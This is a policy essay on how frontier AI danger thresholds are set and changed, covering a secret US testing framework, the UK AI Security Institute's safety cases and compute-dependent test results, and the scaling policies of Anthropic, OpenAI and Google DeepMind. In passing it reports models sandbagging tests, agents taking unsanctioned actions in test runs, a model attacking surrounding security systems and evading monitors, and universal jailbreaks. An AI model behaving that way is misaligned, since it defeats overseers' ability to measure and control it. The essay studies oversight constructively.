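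Anthropic had few good ways to contest the decision. The usual basis for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. If the department relied on the 2018 Act, Anthropic could have asked it to reconsider, applied for a licence, or argued in court that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But a judge could not have used the ordinary standard to overturn the decision for weak evidence.

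Executive Order 14409 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer applies only to the section on testing frontier models. The order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description, because a developer that could lose its best product within days of release has a strong reason to accept a voluntary review first.

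### What outsiders know about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that industry representatives would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

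The known scope is narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes voluntary tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks before its wider release. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. Whether they can matters a great deal to any foreign institute that tests American models.

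The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A large company that has read the criteria can run similar tests in advance and schedule its release around the review. A small developer that hasn't read them may not know that its model is over the threshold. This is a particular problem for open-source developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

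Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued several federal agencies for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The suit first produced 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but in early November the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

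### Secrecy and its costs

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A realistic hacking test might use unpatched flaws in real software, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to attackers. A detailed list of what a model can break into would be almost as useful to them. Developers might also want a low score to avoid the review, and they could train a model to fail published tests while it keeps the underlying ability.

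Secrecy also makes it hard to catch mistakes and favouritism. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that leaving the criteria to a few powerful people is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The public has no evidence of corruption in the framework, but has almost no way to find any. If a future NSA director raised the threshold so that a favoured company's model escaped review, outsiders would see only that the model was not "covered".

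The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the risk of mistakes. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to check either decision. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable.

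This would be a real improvement, particularly for catching technical errors. It is a weaker safeguard against political redefinition, because the centres depend on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor could tell the NSA that a new threshold was too lenient, but the public might never know. The assessors should therefore be able to report disagreements to Congress, at least in classified form.

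The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners". At present, a hospital network or a small bank can't tell how to qualify for early access, and the government could favour its friends. These criteria would be easy to publish, since they concern a partner's role and security rather than any weakness in a model.

### Which parts of the bar could be public

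The NSA could publish most of its standard of evidence without helping an attacker. It could disclose the claim it is testing (for example, that a model can't break into a well-defended company network without expert help), the number of trials, the margin of error, the burden of proof and the name of the official who decides. The EU already publishes comparable information. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American process with the AI Act's public criteria for classifying systems by risk.

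Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question, because a developer that knew it might aim for a score just below it. But aiming precisely is difficult if the tasks stay secret, and a developer that succeeded by making its model worse at hacking would also have made it safer. A model that deliberately does badly on tests is a more serious danger. Hiding the threshold is a poor defence against that, since the model could do as badly as possible.

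Suppose the NSA announced that a model is covered if it completes more than 10% of 200 secret hacking tasks. If a later administration raised the threshold to 50%, everyone could see the change and ask why. But the administration could instead replace the tasks with much harder ones, so that fewer models reached 10%. The NSA could reveal this by running the same older model on both sets and publishing the two scores. If the model completed 12% of the old tasks but only 4% of the new ones, it would no longer be covered, even though the published threshold was still 10%.

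This would let people debate how much risk is acceptable without showing them any attacks, though it wouldn't settle the question. The White House could do most of it by publishing the framework with redactions that leave the criteria readable.

### The five questions for the American framework

1. **Who can change the bar?** The president can rewrite the order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA control the framework, and the NSA's director decides which models it covers. The Commerce Department controls CAISI and can restrict a model through export controls.
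2. **By what act?** A new executive order or a revision of a classified document is enough. Commerce needed only a letter to get two models withdrawn. No legislature votes on any of these.
3. **How fast?** The agencies wrote the framework in 60 days. Anthropic's models were off the market within days of their public release and back 19 days later.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** The government published the order but not the framework, so it could change the threshold without anyone outside noticing. The public reasons for withdrawing Anthropic's models came mostly from press reports.
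5. **Subject to what review?** Very little. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, and export-control decisions escape the usual judicial review. Freedom-of-information suits may eventually expose the criteria but can't change them. Congress could replace the whole arrangement with a law.

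## The UK AI Security Institute and the international network of institutes

Britain has no threshold, secret or public, for frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests many of the same American models as CAISI, in some cases before release. It can't declare a model too dangerous to release, and it influences the standard of evidence only through the tests it develops and the results it publishes.

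### Access by agreement

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It works through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. When AISI finds a problem, it can tell the company, ministers or the public, but the company decides what to do. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) similarly describes AISI's work as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

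The arrangement has produced results. An article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in 2026, AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. (The article's author held a Google policy fellowship, and AISI tests Google's models.)

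AISI relies on companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to be gentle, since a company that dislikes a published result can stop sharing its models. There is little sign so far that AISI has held back. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The US government could also cut off AISI's access, presumably with the same export controls it used against Anthropic's models.

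Pressure for legal powers grew after AISI's own tests went wrong. Over four days in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, and some reached real systems. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI found no resulting harm, and that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called earlier that month for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

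In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's approach. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) includes access to models and a "power to stop" among them, but puts the need to define harms and acceptable risks first. That order makes sense because an official needs to know how much risk is acceptable before deciding whether to stop a release, although Parliament could compel access without settling that question.

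### Safety cases without a regulator

AISI's main contribution to the form of a safety claim is its work on safety cases, which it borrowed from British defence and nuclear practice. In both fields, the party that claims safety bears the burden of proof, and someone with authority reads its case. A nuclear operator must maintain a safety case as a condition of its licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission if the case is inadequate. A defence contractor must provide one to the Ministry of Defence.

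AI developers in Britain have no such reader. In February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that safety cases were probably most useful for companies' internal decisions. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct one for a frontier model. AISI has therefore published sketches and templates for parts of a case.

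The most detailed example concerns cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an "inability argument" that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template doesn't define "unacceptable", because that depends on the model's benefits and on how people value them. It also sets no numerical limit, because nobody could reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm. A government that adopted the template would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

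The developer then divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these it promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This plan could fail if the harm came faster than the response or if the company was reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

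For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer needs to test only the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that can't help with these won't help with harder ones. This assumption is doubtful because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. The developer may also miss attack methods that governments keep secret.

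Since nobody can test a model on a real power station, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The pass mark is based on how well people at each skill level perform without AI. This step fails if the challenges don't resemble real attacks, or if a developer under commercial pressure picks tasks its model does badly on.

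Finally, the developer reports that the model scored below the apprentice's level and argues that this was the model's best performance. The testers may have missed its best performance because they put too little effort into prompts and tools, or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Extra training on worked examples can reveal hidden abilities, but a foreign intelligence agency might have better examples than the testers.

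Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities. Doing so would show that an argument can be much less certain than any of its steps. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If one step failed, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer establish that.

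### When the model gets better

An inability argument works only while the model scores below the threshold. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Two years later, the best models completed about half, and one had completed some tasks that normally require ten years' experience. In 2026, a version of Mythos Preview became the first model to get through both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

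A developer in this position can argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. The first argument is hard to support convincingly. AISI found "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of malicious request, in every system it had tested. The safeguards had improved, though. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. An inability argument would have had the same result for both models, since it does not depend on safeguards. A developer relying on safeguards must specify how many hours of expert attack they need to withstand, and AISI has not set a number.

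### A result that depends on the budget

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Testers usually stop a model working on a long task once it has used a fixed number of tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes. In summer 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of raising that limit.

AISI measures how long a cyber task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For the leading models, this "time horizon" was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

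A developer that tested only at the lower limit could honestly report that its model can't reliably do more than two hours of expert work. An attacker could disprove this by using 20 times as many tokens, which at a hypothetical price of $2 per million would cost $100 per attempt instead of $5. If prices fall, more people could afford the same attack, even though the model hasn't changed.

More computing doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues, who tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found that going beyond the usual published limits added about 12 percentage points on two sets of very hard academic questions. It added 1.3 points or less on two software benchmarks, whose usual limits were already generous, and almost nothing on a medical one. But on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. (The testers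 told the models when they had succeeded. That help would be unrealistic in many fields, but a hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.)

If scores are still rising when a test ends, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, but an argument that the model can't do something needs an upper bound. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Finding it could take a lot of computing. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* requires five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens for one model. The paper also finds that it is hard to predict from older models' results which additional tasks new models will solve.

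Officials could also easily change which models a rule covers, for political reasons, by changing the token limit used in testing. If a rule covered any model able to do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, a leading model would be exempt at a limit of 2.5 million tokens and covered at 50 million, with the same tasks and threshold. Publishing the limit would let others see the change.

### What AISI publishes

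The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 systems. AISI reports success rates, trend lines and margins of error, and normally repeats each task ten times. It does not name the models or companies, and it withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. It warns that it may have underestimated what the models can do, partly because it did not give them as much computing power as possible.

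The secrecy about dangerous tasks is easy to defend, but leaving out the names is worse for the public, because readers learn that one model's safeguards were broken in ten minutes but not which model to avoid. AISI said it aimed to show trends rather than compare developers, and anonymity probably helps it keep its access. It names models elsewhere, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, in a joint test with CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3. But no statute requires it to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result was reassuring or alarming.

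### From safety to security

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a step towards using AI for economic growth and said the institute's work would stay the same.

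The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion of bias. Other critics saw the renaming as an attempt to please the Trump administration, since three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The OECD's policy database describes the renaming more favourably, as broadening the mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats. That seems too favourable, because AISI had already published cyber tests in May 2024.

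The testing methods apparently didn't change. The trend lines in the Trends Report span the renaming and use the same difficulty levels for cyber tasks throughout. AISI also kept studying some social effects, including emotional dependence on chatbots and whether chatbots misinform voters. The renaming therefore changed which harms the institute looks for but not its standards of evidence. The change was still a political redefinition, since ministers needed only an announcement to make it and the government cited no finding that biased AI had become less harmful.

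### Ten institutes and one method

AISI also works with its counterparts abroad. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also drops "safety" from its name. The UK coordinates it in 2026.

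The members have run joint tests, mainly to compare methods. In July 2025, Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents, and Britain led another on cybersecurity. AISI said the participants cared more about problems with the methods than about the scores, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly alter the results.

In February 2026 the network published a list of practices that its members agree on, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should also state the uncertainty in their results, check records of the model's work for errors, and consider different languages and cultures. The open questions included what to keep secret, what to test first when money is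 short, how to test whole systems rather than models, and whether tests should start from a risk model. The last question matters because every later step in an inability argument depends on the risk models.

The network's first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It gives practical advice, such as adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another, so that testers don't tune the model to the questions behind the reported results. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people, which matter most for a claim about weapons. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

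Agreement on how to test is therefore still far from agreement on which results are good enough. Two governments could run the same test, get the same 5% success rate, and reach opposite decisions about release, and they may well want to keep that freedom. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests". The French institute has come closest to discussing a threshold. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it recommends that evaluators first work out which results would change a decision, which means naming a threshold.

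A shared method still offers some protection, because if ten institutes use the same tasks and token limits, a government that wants a more convenient answer has to change its threshold openly or explain why its test differs from the others'. The members would need to agree on token limits for this to work, and in their guide they have so far only asked evaluators to document such settings.

### The five questions for AISI and the network

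1. **Who can change the bar?** Developers decide what result is good enough for release. AISI chooses its tests, ministers choose its subjects, and Parliament could create a binding bar. The network can only recommend methods.
2. **By what act?** Ministers changed AISI's scope with an announcement. AISI can change a test or a token limit by itself, and a company can end its cooperation. Binding powers would take an Act of Parliament.
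3. **How fast?** The renaming took effect in a day, and AISI can alter a test between one model and the next. The network needed about seven months from its San Diego meeting in December 2025 to produce its first guide.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** AISI explains many of its methods publicly but withholds those for high-risk tests. Ministers gave reasons for the 2025 change, though no new evidence.
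5. **Subject to what review?** Parliamentary committees can question ministers and publish criticism. Courts have little to review, because AISI makes no binding decisions. Other institutes can repeat its tests if they have the tasks and access to the model.

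## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own bar

AISI can report a dangerous weakness in a model, but the model's developer decides whether to release it. Many developers have published frameworks that are supposed to guide this decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover some of the most capable models. Each company sets its own bar, judges its own models against it and can change it. Anthropic records its revisions in the most detail, so its log is the best place to see why a company changes its bar.

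### What each company counts as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon. A third threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and a fourth covers models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

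OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is rated High if it can give novices meaningful help creating known threats, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can create one without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High in biology or cyberattacks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

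Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels" in similar areas. In April 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", which it describes as a trigger for proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

The companies disagree about which harms belong on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Both companies could read much the same research, so the difference probably reflects a judgement about which harms matter. (Both have signed the EU Code, which requires them to consider manipulation anyway.)

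### How a company shows that a model is below the line

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities. If the results are unclear, the company can add red-teaming by experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not the scores alone.

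Google DeepMind similarly combines early-warning tests with a wider assessment and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic named its tests in advance until October 2024, when it stopped because its best tests changed too often. It began instead to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped its safety buffer, which had required tests to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. The old rule was hard to comply with, and if nobody knew how to measure the buffer, it was also a bad rule.

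### From safety levels to "a strong argument"

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards matched to levels of ability. For instance, a model that crossed the threshold for known biological weapons needed "ASL-3" protections. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

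Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced its lists of future safeguards with the arguments developers should make for safety. For known weapons, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft, but a developer could make the argument another way.

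This is close to a safety case. Its weakness is that Anthropic does not define "strong". The company concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demand for a strong argument is one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes of these that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap between plan and recommendation depends on the threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry recommendation as well. For novel weapons, it recommends that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to succeed in jailbreaking or stealing a model, which probably means level 4 security on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans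 to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

Anthropic's firmest commitments are therefore about disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that sets out its evidence, the risk that remains after safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

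The roadmap has produced some useful evidence about safeguards. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that could match the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters since April. A test that finds at least as much as hundreds of motivated people is more informative than one of unknown strength, but it doesn't establish how hard a filter must be to break before Anthropic considers it good enough.

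### Who decides that the argument is strong enough

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans that depend on it. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after they have approved the report. (The Trust is a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors.)

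Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company can use the argument to proceed while admitting that the total risk is high.

However, the board could remove the Trust's veto even if the Trust objected, because it approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Trust and doesn't need its consent. The Trust's power to appoint directors makes this less likely, but the policy doesn't prevent it.

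At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. None of the three gives an outsider a veto over a release. (Anthropic's policy does require outside review in some cases.)

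### Three changes at Anthropic

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. It said large-scale biological misuse would require many people to have an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. The danger from automated research was mainly that a model would commit sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

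These reasons are plausible, though a single thief who posted a model online would also give many people an unguarded copy. But the reasons are based on argument rather than findings, and Anthropic could have given them when it wrote the standard. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. The timing suggests that the difficulty of complying played a part, although Anthropic never said so.

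The second case dates from February 2026, when Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about the risks of misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

New evidence did drive this change, in that better models had made the old tests less informative. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so the public got much of what crossing the threshold would have triggered. But when it released Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had let doubt about biological weapons count against the model, whereas this time it relied on a judgement that it admitted was subjective. Two weeks later, it published the rewrite that made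 argument the standard throughout.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. In a March 2025 version, it covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme.

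The difference between helping experts and replacing them mattered in June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards, so it would have been much harder to argue that the model fell below a threshold of substantial help.

The new wording may describe the danger better, since a wealthy group that already has the right specialists gains less from a model. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every change and returned to the subject in its August *Risk Report* (2026). But the company's log entry cites no new finding about weapons. This looks like a change of definition, and Anthropic presumably had a good idea of what its next model could do when it made the change.

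### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic has had even more trouble defining its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, or 9 in total. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, a factor of 81.

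In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the pace must be double both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI tools bring it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the pace, because each year brings what would have been two years of progress (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold isn't met because 9 was the normal pace before the slowdown. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and progress in this example might continue at a steady rate. This reasoning is coherent, but it also means that AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research without meeting the threshold.

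Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amended share prospectus of 10 November. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". That is a good feature of the text, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the line by July.)

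The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop at this point. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to fund ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

On 30 November, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy leaves the company free to pause or resume whenever it sees fit.

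### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened security at once, which put the burden of proof on whoever claimed the model was safe.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level, but apparently never did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale work continued. The company wrote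 that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. In the same document, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Within a month, OpenAI had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed and decided that Astra's were sufficient.

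Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. In one set of these tests, Sol without its usual safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations that month, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

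The framework can't settle whether this was enough, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no minimum refusal rate or maximum chance of disaster. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case largely supports this objection, although the framework did have some effect. OpenAI delayed a valuable product and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

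OpenAI now wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### When a rival has already taken the risk

All three companies have left themselves room to respond to their competitors. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously,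 OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

The conditions are better than none, but they let the least careful developer set the minimum standard for the others. The word "meaningfully" is also a problem, because several companies could each consider their own added risk too small to matter. If five developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 10%, together they raise it by 61%.

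Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Rivals' behaviour can therefore influence an ordinary decision without the public announcement that a formal adjustment to OpenAI's requirements would need.

Google DeepMind's version mainly concerns security. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the company holds that security measures deliver their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, stated more bluntly that Google's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

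Under Anthropic's policy, the marginal-risk argument can justify going ahead, but an appendix commits the company to delay in two situations once it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

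Each commitment depends on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may never get, because companies keep their unreleased models and many of their security measures secret. If that evidence is inconclusive, neither commitment applies.

### Can a company bind itself?

The companies' defence has two parts. One is that the first thresholds were guesses. For example, Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached a specified level of ability to copy themselves and survive without help, but the company later concluded that this level did not warrant them. A company that could never correct such mistakes would waste effort on the wrong dangers and might neglect real ones.

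One company's restraint also may not make the world safer. In a hypothetical example, four developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 3.9%. If one stops, the combined risk falls to 3.0%. But if its customers and researchers move to a careless rival and raise that rival's risk to 2.5%, the combined risk rises to 4.4%. Anthropic made essentially this argument for its rewrite, but acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

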